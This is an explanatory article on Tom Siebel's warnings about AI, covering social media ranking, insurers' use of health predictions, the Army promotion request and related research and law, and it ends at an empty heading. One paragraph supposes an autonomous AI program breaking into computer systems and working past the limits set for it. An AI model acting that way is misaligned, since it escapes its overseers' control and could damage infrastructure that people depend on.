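# Tom Siebel's warnings about harmful uses of AI, lost privacy and social media

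## What does Tom Siebel warn about, and which fears does he set aside?

Thomas M. Siebel is the American founder, chairman and chief executive of the business software company C3 AI. Since 2018 he has argued in interviews and talks that the dangers of artificial intelligence worth fearing come from ordinary uses of it: social media manipulating their users, insurers using health predictions, and governments watching and rating their citizens. He is far less worried that machines will become more intelligent than people and escape their control. His company sells AI to customers including oil companies and the American military, and he expects the technology to do a great deal of good.

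Siebel studied history at the University of Illinois, then business and computer science. He told the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, that he joined the database company Oracle when it had 20 or 30 employees. In 1993 he and Pat House started Siebel Systems, which sold software for managing sales and customers and grew to $2 billion a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *C3 AI's Tom Siebel sees power and peril in AI's march* (2023). Oracle agreed to buy it in 2005 for $5.85 billion, and Siebel founded C3 AI in 2009. In early 2025 an autoimmune disease left him blind, and that July C3 AI announced a search for a new chief executive (*Tom Siebel and the Board Initiate Search for Successor CEO*). His successor, Stephen Ehikian, cut the staff from 1,075 to 700, but the company still lost $470.4 million on revenue of $250.3 million in the year to April 2026, according to Constellation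 Research's *C3.ai's Siebel plots turnaround*. Siebel, who has recovered part of his sight, returned as chief executive on 8 May 2026.

C3 AI became known for predictive models, programs that learn from past records to estimate how likely a future event is. They are typically used for predictive maintenance. For example, a model analyses years of sensor data from a type of pump, along with the dates on which such pumps failed, to find the patterns that preceded failures. When a working pump starts to show one of those patterns, the software flags it so that a crew can replace the part in time. Similar models forecast demand, catch fraud or identify customers who are about to leave. Kahn (2020), in *Tom Siebel, CEO of C3.ai, discusses failure and the future*, reported that three industrial firms (Baker Hughes, Engie and Caterpillar) supplied 44% of sales. By 2024 the business had shifted towards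 government, and the interviewer in Runtime's *C3 AI's Tom Siebel, on a troubling AI request from DC* put more than half of its customers in government or in industries close to defence. 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai CEO Siebel declares C3 Code the company's only product* (2026) reports that Siebel told investors in December 2026 that C3 AI now sells only C3 Code, which companies use to build their own AI applications.

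### The record since 2018

Siebel's public warnings go back at least to the spring of 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal revealed that a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. *Tom Siebel Is Both Delighted And Worried About AI* (2018), published by Barron's on 25 May, described his outlook as a "mix of enthusiasm and dread". That autumn, on CNBC's *Squawk Alley*, he called for regulation of social media, which he said "threatens the very roots of freedom and democracy". The segment dates from about 3 October, when the University of Illinois listed CNBC's *Unregulated Social Media 'Threatens The Very Roots Of Freedom'* (2018). There seems to be no record of a similar warning on CNBC in 2023. He appeared on the channel that February, but C3 AI's summary, *CEO Tom Siebel on Integrating Generative AI Into the C3 AI Platform* (2023), covers only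 a new search product.

On 1 November 2018, Siebel spoke with Alexandra Suich Bass of *The Economist* at the Commonwealth Club (2018) in San Francisco. They spent a good part of the evening on privacy. "The industry is not regulating itself," he said, and he warned that "we'll be sorry" if nobody dealt with the problem.

In TechRadar's undated *AI systems are a threat*, Siebel names privacy and the weak security of connected devices as the pressing dangers, and cites Facebook as proof that companies will not restrain themselves. The article refers to the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, and says C3 AI had spent about ten years on its software. Counting from 2009, that suggests a date of 2018 or 2019. In March 2019, Forbes' *Don't Make These AI Blunders* quoted him calling Cambridge Analytica "just a dress rehearsal".

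Siebel then gave *Fortune* two interviews in late 2020. In October, he said, "If government does not regulate, we will be sorry" (Moore, 2020, *This A.I. CEO says if governments don't regulate technology*). He worried about the use of AI in "human systems", where it could worsen bias, criminal punishment and military action. On 9 December, the day C3 AI's shares began trading, he told Kahn that social media companies in particular were using AI to "enormous social detriment". He wanted the incoming Biden administration to regulate them and the use of personal data in training AI. He also pressed for more spending on military AI, because "we're at war with China in artificial intelligence".

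Most of Siebel's warnings come from 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI. On 14 April he told SiliconANGLE that software could now manipulate two or three billion people "at the level of the limbic brain", the part that handles emotion. His best-known warnings came at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. The session was on 2 May according to the conference programme, MIT Technology Review's *Regulating Success* (2023), although the transcript in Hi-Network's *Q&A* (2023), a repost from Computerworld, is dated November. He said there that social media "may be the most destructive invention in the history of mankind", and "We don't need ChatGPT for that." He then discussed health predictions and two government requests he had refused, one to find "extremists" in the population and one to choose which soldiers the Army should promote.

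In September the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, ordered a study of generative AI, and Siebel praised it on television. When the host asked whether privacy was the biggest risk, Siebel replied that "there are risks that are bigger than privacy" (Fox Business, *CEO backs Gov. Newsom's 'unusual' executive order to study AI's risk*). He meant health care rationing and social scoring, the practice of rating people on their behaviour and using the rating to grant or refuse them services and rights. By 5 October he was blunter, saying "Privacy is over" in Fortune India's *For All Its Merits, AI Has a Darker Side* (2023), and he expected Chinese-style scoring to spread "all over the world".

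A month later he told *Fortune* that AI must not misuse private information, spread "social health hazards", interfere with democratic processes or serve sensitive military purposes without civilian oversight, according to the summary in *AI and ethics* (Kell, 8 November 2023). The next day, Axios' *C3.ai's Siebel says AI will anoint new tech giants* (2023) reported that he advised Washington to "deal with the problems we have now" by leaving giant AI programs alone and addressing the damage social media does to young women.

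"The downside is really dark," Siebel told Runtime in an April 2024 interview, pointing to software that predicts who will become a criminal. Runtime published excerpts in its newsletter *Washington wanted C3 AI to find "extremists"*. In September 2024, Siebel came out against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI.

Siebel then gave fewer warnings. His longest recent conversation is with Condoleezza Rice for the Hoover Institution, which announced it on 31 July 2026 in *VDH on What Comes Next with Iran* (2026). He says in it that he lost his sight "almost a year ago", so they must have recorded it early that year. Rice asked for his greatest hopes for AI and for any warning signs. He hoped for a language model on every phone, in every language, that could explain how to drill a well or manage a breech birth, and after that a prosperity "unimaginable and magical". The closest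 he came to a warning was a passing mention of "magic stuff" and "all the demons associated with that". He did not call the technology terrifying, as he had before, but he took nothing back, and one friendly programme about American success is too little evidence that he changed his mind.

Much of the record comes from friendly settings. Rice introduced Siebel as a friend of many years. Alan Murray, then *Fortune*'s chief executive, co-hosted the October 2020 podcast. He also co-wrote *C3.ai CEO Tom Siebel outlines how AI will transform companies* (Gordon and Murray, 2024), a newsletter from C3 AI's own customer event. It presented a technique for making language models answer from retrieved documents as a cure for AI's risks. Few of these interviewers pressed Siebel for evidence.

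### Machines and people

At EmTech, the magazine's editor, Mat Honan, asked Siebel what ethical and unethical uses of AI look like. Siebel's rule of thumb was that AI raises no ethical problem when it deals with physical systems, with "pressure, temperature, velocity, torque". His example was a model that predicts equipment failure on a Shell oil rig. But when AI deals with sociology, he said, "it gets pretty slippery, pretty fast".

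Siebel did not explain why he drew the line there, but some reasons are easy to see. A pump has no interests, and a false alarm about one leads only to an inspection. The training data also differ. Records about pumps show whether a part broke, while records about people often show what other people decided, such as whom a board promoted or whom the police arrested. A model that learns from those decisions also learns the prejudice in them. Siebel calls this cultural bias, and it was his reason for refusing the Army. Predictions about people can also be self-fulfilling, because an officer whom the software rates poorly gets no command in which to prove the rating wrong.

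In the April interview with SiliconANGLE, Siebel used an earlier version of the test, which asked whether anyone can explain the model's answer. He said that C3 AI can explain models that use supervised learning (from labelled examples) or unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data), but that neural networks and large language models "become unexplainable". These categories overlap, since engineers also train many neural networks by supervised learning, and a model's opacity depends mostly on its size and structure. His conclusion still holds without the division. He would accept an opaque network that distinguishes a MiG fighter from a Boeing 737, because people can measure how often it is right, but he would not accept one used to judge people.

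Both versions sort cases by what the model analyzes, but some cases are hard to place in one category. When CNBC visited C3 AI's headquarters, staff showed a system the company had built that films a person's eyes and estimates how alert he is. It correctly identified the camera operator as tired, according to C3 AI's page *An Interview with Tom Siebel on CBNC.com*, which suggests using the system in self-driving cars or for anyone who operates a machine. In a vehicle, its purpose is physical, to keep the vehicle on the road, but its data come from a worker's body. Few people would object if the system sounded an alarm in the cab and then deleted the reading. But if the employer keeps the readings, a manager can see who tires first and use that to cut shifts or guess at an illness.

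Ordinary maintenance software can be used to monitor workers, even without a camera. A system might log the torque on every bolt, with the time and the technician's name. Sorting the log by bolt helps predict which joint will fail, but the same data can be sorted by name to rank the technicians.

The rule also allows some uses of AI that monitor only machines but where an error can kill people. At the Commonwealth Club, Siebel recalled the night in 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch that had not happened, and a duty officer doubted it. He concluded that AI systems must never operate unaided. Yet his later rule would have allowed that system, because it used only physical signals. It would also allow the 737, which carries passengers. The rule is useful as a first sort, mainly because it shows where cultural bias is likely to get in. Finding the harm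 requires asking who will act on the output and what else they can do with the data. Siebel moved some way towards that view in 2024, when he told Runtime that the gathering of data is "unstoppable" and that the law should govern its use.

### The fears he ranks lower

Siebel has named different dangers as his main concern at different times. In the TechRadar interview it was privacy, along with fragile infrastructure. In May 2023 he suggested that social media might be the worst invention in history. In September he described some risks as "bigger than privacy", but in November Kell reported that privacy was his biggest concern. These answers can be partly reconciled, because rationed care and social scoring both depend on someone holding intimate data about everyone. A person could therefore call the data the main worry one day and its use the next. But Siebel has never made that argument,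 and he was answering interviewers' questions more than giving a considered ranking.

Siebel has more consistently given little weight to Elon Musk's fears about AI. TechRadar quotes Musk as saying in 2017 that AI is "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and that regulators should act before the danger arrives. Siebel responded that Musk's recent comments did "not appear to be that well-grounded" and that his call to regulate algorithms was a publicity stunt. In 2023, Siebel told Fortune India that he was "not a big believer" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and that he did not expect it "anytime soon".

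One of the several reasons he has offered over the years concerns the human mind. At the Commonwealth Club he granted that AI beats people at single tasks but said that no one system could beat a human at both chess and Go: "People underestimate the complexity of the human being." The example was already out of date, because by the end of 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero had mastered both games with one method, though it trained separately for each. He made a narrower claim to the German magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, saying that AI will not surpass human intelligence, at least in creativity (Hohensee, *Tom Siebel's Warning to the World*). In a speech at his old university in October 2024, he said that the best supercomputer still "runs on sugar between our ears" (Adams, 2024, *Tom Siebel*). These are intuitions about the brain, and he has not said what a machine would have to do to overturn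 them. In the Fortune India interview he said in almost the same breath that computers are "past the Turing test", so that he would soon be unable to tell a caller from a machine.

His other reasons don't show that the danger is unlikely. "When does a computer algorithm become AI?" he asked TechRadar, arguing that nobody can draw the line and so no agency can police it. If he is right, that is a reason to doubt regulation, but it doesn't reduce the risk. He also distrusts the executives who warn of the danger. He told Axios that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google were "playing rope-a-dope with Congress" when they invited regulation. They may have been, but the danger they described could still be real. His best argument is that social media is doing damage now and Washington's attention is limited. The strength of that argument depends on whether the other danger is still remote.

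Siebel has also set aside the fear of mass unemployment, though on this his view changed. In 2018 he wanted displaced workers "at the top of the US agenda". By April 2023 he expected AI to create a hundred jobs for each one it destroyed, a figure based on analogies with the printing press and the steam engine.

Siebel does not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe. He has said that losing the power grid would kill about nine in ten people in Britain or the United States, that Russians could shut down the American grid within an hour, and that AI will make decisions in military "kill chains" without human intervention. These warnings make his opposition to SB 1047 awkward, because the bill covered harms close to the disaster he describes. It would have held large AI companies responsible if their models caused mass casualties or shut down critical infrastructure (Confino, 2024, *Tom Siebel*).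 He opposed it because he thinks the models are too complex for regulators to judge.

Even if the doubts about AGI are right, people could still lose control of AI. A program that carries out long tasks on its own would not need to match people at everything to get into systems its makers never meant it to touch. It would only have to be good at breaking into computers and keep working on its task past the limits set for it. The result would fall well short of the end of civilisation that Musk had in mind, but it could still do great damage. Power companies and banks also run on computer systems, and Siebel has called those systems fragile since his interview with TechRadar.

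## Could insurers and employers use AI predictions against people?

Siebel uses the term "precision health" for predicting and treating disease person by person, using health records, genomes and sensor data. He expects it to become the largest commercial application of AI, and he told the EmTech audience he was "particularly concerned about" it.

Siebel's argument begins with a government or company pooling the health records and genome sequences of a whole population. He thought this was already under way, and in Hi-Network's transcript he mentions a British project costing perhaps £400 million and a billion-dollar one at the US Veterans Administration. Engineers then train a model on the pooled data to predict who will receive which diagnosis within five years, and doctors use the predictions to act early. His example in TechRadar was diabetes, which doctors could start treating now instead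 of "in the emergency room in five years". Phones and wearable sensors would extend this care to people who rarely see a doctor.

The predictions are also worth money to whoever pays for the care. Insurers have long wanted to charge more for pre-existing conditions, the illnesses a customer had before buying the policy. With a forecast, they could also charge more to healthy people who are likely to become ill. "Who cares about pre-existing conditions," Siebel asked at EmTech, and he told anyone who doubted that insurers would set rates this way to "get over it, because it will." He does not expect public systems to behave better. A health service that charges no premiums can still use predictions to decide who waits, and he told Fortune India that a queue lasting "forever" has the same result as a refusal.

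### How accurate are the predictions?

Siebel said the models would work with "very high levels of precision and recall". Recall is the share of people who will fall ill that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who do fall ill. A model can easily have one without the other. For example, if it flags everybody, its recall is perfect, but its precision is only the share of all people who will fall ill.

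Researchers often report a third measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who will get the disease than to a random person who won't. *TEDDY* (2026), a paper on a model for children's diagnoses, describes the scale as one where "0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation".

The best-known model of the kind Siebel describes is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) presented in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. It has the same basic design as the language model behind a chatbot, which predicts the next word from the words so far. Delphi-2M predicts a person's next diagnosis, and how soon it will come, from their earlier diagnoses, their age at each one, and their sex, weight, smoking and drinking. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large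 British health study, and it covers more than 1,000 diseases.

Delphi-2M had an average AUC of about 0.76 on volunteers whose data was not used to train it, falling to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Shmatko and colleagues then ran it, without retraining, on the records of 1.93 million Danes, where its average AUC was 0.67. It matched the standard risk scores for heart disease and dementia. For diabetes, Siebel's example, it did worse than a single blood marker that doctors already use. The researchers also used it to simulate the later lives of people aged 60. About 17% of the diagnoses it predicted for the first year were right, compared with 12–13% for predictions based on age and sex alone. Twenty years ahead, less than 14% of its predictions were right. They caution that chance strongly influences the predictions and that a range of outcomes is possible for any one person.

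Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) report precision and recall, which an AUC doesn't measure, in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*. They trained their model, RAVEN, on the records of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. They tested it on seven diseases and left out anyone who fell ill within a year of the prediction, to avoid counting illnesses that were already developing. When they flagged the 5% of cases with the highest predicted five-year risk, they caught between 12% and 29% of future patients, depending on the disease. Precision ranged from 0.42% for pancreatic cancer to 27% for arthritis of the knee.

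*Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026) describes a third model, with the opposite trade-off. More than half of its predictions were right for the diseases it predicted at all, but it found only 10% of the diagnoses on average.

None of these results reach the "very high" precision and recall Siebel described. But he was talking about the future, and he assumed far more data, including genomes, which neither Delphi-2M nor RAVEN used. More data improves predictions, but slowly. When Gao and colleagues trained RAVEN on all their training records instead of a tenth of them, its average five-year AUC rose only from 0.723 to 0.752.

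### Why a weak model can still set prices

An insurer only needs to identify groups whose average costs differ, not which individuals will fall ill. In an invented population of 1,000,000 people, 50,000 will get an illness that costs $20,000 to treat. A strong model that flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else would flag 40,000 people correctly and 95,000 wrongly.

Those figures overstate the technology's accuracy, since they imply an AUC of at least 0.85. The weaker model in the table, which flags 5% of the population and identifies 20% of the future patients, is closer to RAVEN.

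| Group | People | Fall ill | Share who fall ill | Expected cost a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, flagged | 135,000 | 40,000 | 29.6% | about $5,900 |
| Strong model, not flagged | 865,000 | 10,000 | 1.2% | about $230 |
| Weaker model, flagged | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% | $4,000 |
| Weaker model, not flagged | 950,000 | 40,000 | 4.2% | about $840 |

Without a model, an insurer would have to charge everyone $1,000 to cover its costs. A rival with the strong model could offer the unflagged people a policy for $500 and still make money. The first insurer would be left with the customers most likely to fall ill and would have to raise its price, so competition would push it to buy a model too. The flagged people would then pay nearly six times the old premium, though most of them would never get the illness.

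Even the weaker model separates two groups whose costs differ almost fivefold. The insurer needs accurate probabilities as well as a ranking. RAVEN's raw scores were poor as probabilities, but a simple statistical correction fixed most of the problem.

Doctors need more accurate predictions, because every false alarm puts someone through a test or a treatment. When Gao and colleagues flagged the 1% of people with the highest predicted risk of pancreatic cancer, fewer than one in a hundred of them went on to get it. Few doctors would scan more than a hundred people to find one tumour. Siebel's claim about accuracy is wrong, but his argument still holds, and in a way the problem is worse, because a mediocre model may be good enough for insurers to set prices before it is good enough for doctors to guide treatment.

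### What the law allows

American law, however, prevents insurers from using such predictions in much of the market Siebel has in mind. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has let insurers that sell health policies to individuals and small firms vary prices only by age, tobacco use, where the customer lives and how many family members the policy covers. These insurers can't charge more because of a disease forecast, however accurate, and they must accept applicants regardless of health. For these policies, Siebel's unqualified "it will" is wrong unless Congress changes the law.

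Even in health insurance, the protections have gaps. Short-term plans fall outside the Act, and their sellers can turn sick people away. Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, leaves bills that many members cover with a private top-up policy. In most states, insurers can ask about members' health if they apply late for one of these policies. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and buy insurance only against very large ones. That insurer can set worse terms for a particular worker whose bills it expects to be high.

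A second law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic tests or family medical history. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Florida extended the ban on using genetic tests to these insurers in 2020, but few states have gone as far. The Act also doesn't cover predictions from a model like Delphi-2M, which uses diagnoses and habits. Life insurers already ask applicants for their medical records and price by health, so they could run such a model on those records. Siebel talks mostly about health insurance, but his prediction about rates is much more likely to come true in these other markets.

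Shmatko and colleagues name insurers among the possible users of Delphi-type models and note that such uses "require less regulation" than treatment decisions. They describe forecasting the needs of regions and groups, not setting prices for individuals. But the model predicts one person at a time, so only rules and contracts would stop an insurer from using it to set individual prices.

### Is AI already rationing care?

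Siebel also predicted, on Fox Business, that AI "will be used to ration health care". Two American cases come close to this, but both concern decisions about care that patients want now rather than illnesses they may get in five years.

The older case is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, which are the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used a flawed AI program to deny care to elderly patients. The program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

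The complaint's most quoted figure, a 90% error rate, comes from denials that patients had overturned on appeal. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so, so the figure doesn't show how often the other denials were wrong. The low appeal rate is itself troubling, because it means that even a bad denial usually stands.

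In February 2025 the judge threw out several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. As of late September 2026, the suit had forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. On the wider dispute, Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reports of blanket denials made with AI have increased and have led to lawsuits, congressional investigations, and hospitals and doctors leaving insurers' networks.

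The other case is a government trial called WISeR, which Medicare began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must get permission for more than a dozen kinds of procedure that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests and receive a share of what Medicare saves by not paying, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

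The trial started badly. By 6 February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters by late February. Hospitals in Washington State said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) found doctors and patients calling the trial "horrendous", while officials defended it as a way to cut fraud and costs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the government's records and published about 1,000 pages in September. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) wrote for the group that the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm.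 Hanson examined warning letters released in October and notes that they do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

The best evidence on how WISeR affected care is Neprash and Barnett's study, published in *JAMA* in October 2026 and summarised by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services fell by 22% in the six states and by 4% elsewhere. Use of services that officials had planned to include but then left out did not change significantly, so the permission rule probably caused the drop.

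The trial reduced care, though the effect faded in the second quarter. Whether this is the rationing Siebel fears depends on whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful, which the study could not determine. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center think the trial could save Medicare money. AI's role in the reduction is also unclear, because the comparison was with states that required no permission, not with states where people alone reviewed the requests. The contractors' pay may matter more than their software, since a reviewer who earns more when Medicare pays less has a reason to refuse requests whether or not AI is involved.

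WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, but Congress may end it sooner. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that Medicare should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. In June a House committee voted to cut off the programme's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The current funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could use the next one to end the trial.

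### C3 AI's work for the health department

Siebel's own company, C3 AI, is helping to carry out the first step of his argument. In December 2025 it announced that the US Department of Health and Human Services had chosen it to combine disease data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with Medicare, Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), claims and state registry records. The stated purposes are medical research, public health analysis and "program integrity", which mostly means catching fraud and improper payments. Siebel was no longer chief executive by then, but C3 AI had said he would stay on as executive chairman, with strategy and customer relationships among his duties.

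C3 AI had worked for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) before, under a five-year, $90 million agreement it shared with the software firm CITI (C3 AI, 2022). In May 2025 the department announced its own platform to link insurance claims, medical records and data from wearable devices, first for research on autism (HHS, 2025). C3 AI does not describe its system as part of that platform.

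C3 AI's *Modernizing Public Health with Enterprise AI* (2026) describes the system's two parts in more detail. One gives researchers and care providers access to combined NIH disease databases. The other joins Medicare records with the states' Medicaid records so that officials can find people who claim the same benefit in two states. Neither description mentions genomes or five-year predictions about individuals.

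The safeguards are general. The December announcement promises "strict privacy and security requirements", and a partner firm, Fleet Health, describes a "zero-trust framework", a security design that checks every request for access. According to the later account, researchers see "obfuscated" data, and the platform can run on government-controlled servers and in settings that comply with federal security rules and the medical privacy law. These measures protect against hackers and snooping, but Siebel worried about what the rightful holder of the data would do with it. C3 AI has not stated a ban on using the joined records to decide who gets coverage or care.

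C3 AI also works for private insurers, the companies Siebel said would not "act beneficially". It turns their contracts and policies into automated checks on incoming claims, and says this doubles the number of claims a reviewer can handle. Checking a bill against a contract is different from predicting who will fall ill, and it can catch real overcharging.

### Employers and the Army

Siebel is much vaguer about employers. In C3 AI's summary of his 2018 CNBC appearance, he says that insurers and the government will know "things about us that maybe we don't want to know", and adds that "there are implications for jobs" without explaining what they are. He does not seem to have plainly said in any interview or talk that employers will use health predictions.

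Employers would have a motive, since many large American employers pay their workers' medical bills. The Americans with Disabilities Act at least partly prevents this. Employers may not ask about an applicant's health before making a job offer, and afterwards they may not reject someone because of a disability unless it prevents the person from doing the job safely and well. But the Act gives weaker protection to people who have not yet developed an illness. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the railway BNSF, which had refused Ronald Shell a job because his obesity put him at risk of sleep apnoea, diabetes and heart disease. The court found that the Act did not cover impairments Shell did not yet have. Disease forecasts identify people in the same position. The ruling binds courts in only three states, but it shows that Siebel could have made a stronger case about employers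 than he did.

Siebel's employment story is about promotion. At EmTech he said that an undersecretary of the Army had visited him in California and asked for an AI system to decide postings and promotions for about a million and a half people, including reserves. Siebel replied that C3 AI could have it running in six months and that it was "a really bad idea". He said the system's answer to any question would be "white, male, went to West Point", the Army's elite academy. He also expected to end up on the front page of *The New York Times* and then before Congress.

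Siebel told Runtime the same story a year later without naming the service. He added that private companies had asked for similar systems and that C3 AI had refused them too. The two versions agree on the main points, but both come from Siebel, and no official or document seems to confirm the request. At EmTech he dated the request to "2020 or 2021" and said it did not come from the Biden administration, so it can't have been later than January 2021.

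His prediction about the result is also untested, since C3 AI never built the system, but similar failures make it plausible. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting program because it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". The program had been trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan, of the University of Washington, put more than 500 CVs through three language models under different names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%. In 2025, however, Rozado found that chatbots choosing between matched candidates picked the woman more often.

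Deleting race and sex from the Army's records would not have solved the problem, because a model can pick up the same pattern from the academy an officer attended or the posts he has held. The Army's choice of what to predict would matter more. The performance of officers' units might be a fairer target than past promotions, at least for officers who had held a command.

Turning down the software did not make the Army's promotions fair either, because human boards still decided them. In 2020 the Army stopped showing the boards photographs of candidates, out of concern about the same prejudice.

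## Does social media do the harm he describes, and does AI make it worse?

Siebel made several charges against social media at EmTech, and the evidence for them varies widely. According to Hi-Network's transcript, he said that companies use smartphones to manipulate two to three billion people. He said that social media is addictive and causes depression, loneliness, body-image problems and suicide, particularly among young women. He also called it "the primary exchange for the slave trade in the Middle East and Asia" and said it threatens free and open democracy.

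His own account of history includes candidates other than social media for "most destructive invention". Five months later he told Fortune India that the printing press led to more than a century of religious wars, and that the steam engine arguably contributed to both world wars.

### How the software ranks posts

Siebel counts these as harms of AI because AI chooses the posts. A social media service has far more posts than any user could read, so software called a recommender system chooses which ones each user sees and in what order. Like C3 AI's maintenance software, it uses predictive models, but these learn from clicks instead of sensor readings. They estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

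Suppose a service scores posts by counting a like as 1 and a comment as 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20. A provocative post about immigration has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.34. The service shows the provocative post first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants users to be angry, because the service weights a comment ten times as heavily as a like.

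Real weights can be more uneven. In the ranking code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Facebook once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that when Facebook cut that weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

Companies were ranking posts this way long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Siebel was complaining about the results by 2020, when he told Kahn that social media was harming young people's mental health and spreading polarisation and disinformation.

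### Manipulation and addiction

Siebel's figure of two to three billion is about right as a count of users, since Facebook alone had about three billion monthly users in 2023. It is harder to show that the services manipulate all those people.

Facebook has influenced its users without their noticing, though very weakly. In a week-long experiment on 689,003 users in 2012, it secretly hid some of the cheerful posts from some people and some of the gloomy posts from others. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words in their own, by about one word in a thousand.

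Small effects can still add up. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated that the reminder produced 340,000 extra votes.

The evidence for addiction is stronger. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some of about 2,000 American smartphone users to cut back for three weeks and gave others a tool to limit their own use. Those who were paid kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. The researchers attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

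That makes the services habit-forming for many people, but addiction in the medical sense is a stronger claim. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder but has no such diagnosis for social media. Siebel's remark that the services regulate dopamine adds little, because the brain also releases dopamine in response to food and other ordinary pleasures.

### Mental health

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, they found that its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. A drop of that size would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 47th from the bottom.

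This supports Siebel's charge but not his explanation for it. Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, after it had reached the colleges, so software that chooses posts can hardly explain the early harm. Braghieri and colleagues think the more likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

In the largest experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid about 35,000 American adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram. Some stopped for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the others for only one. In results published in 2025, the longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. The improvement on Instagram came mainly from women under 25, for whom it was about 0.11. That fits Siebel's emphasis on young women, although the researchers called this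 breakdown exploratory and included nobody under 18.

Several researchers dispute that social media has caused the wider decline in teenagers' mental health. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescents, wrote in *Nature* the same year that the idea of an epidemic of mental illness caused by technology "is not supported by science". Jonathan Haidt, the best-known advocate of that idea, objects that Ferguson's average includes experiments that lasted only days, during which people may have been suffering from withdrawal. He also argues that a teenager gains little by quitting while all her friends stay online, so experiments on individuals underestimate what a whole school would gain by quitting together.

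An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Facebook's own researchers found that about a third of the teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Suicide is too rare for experiments of this size to measure. In 2022 a British coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of material about self-harm. Her case shows that the harm Siebel describes can happen, but not how often. He is right that social media damages some young women's health, but he was wrong to present an "enormous health problem" as settled.

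### The courts and Australia's ban

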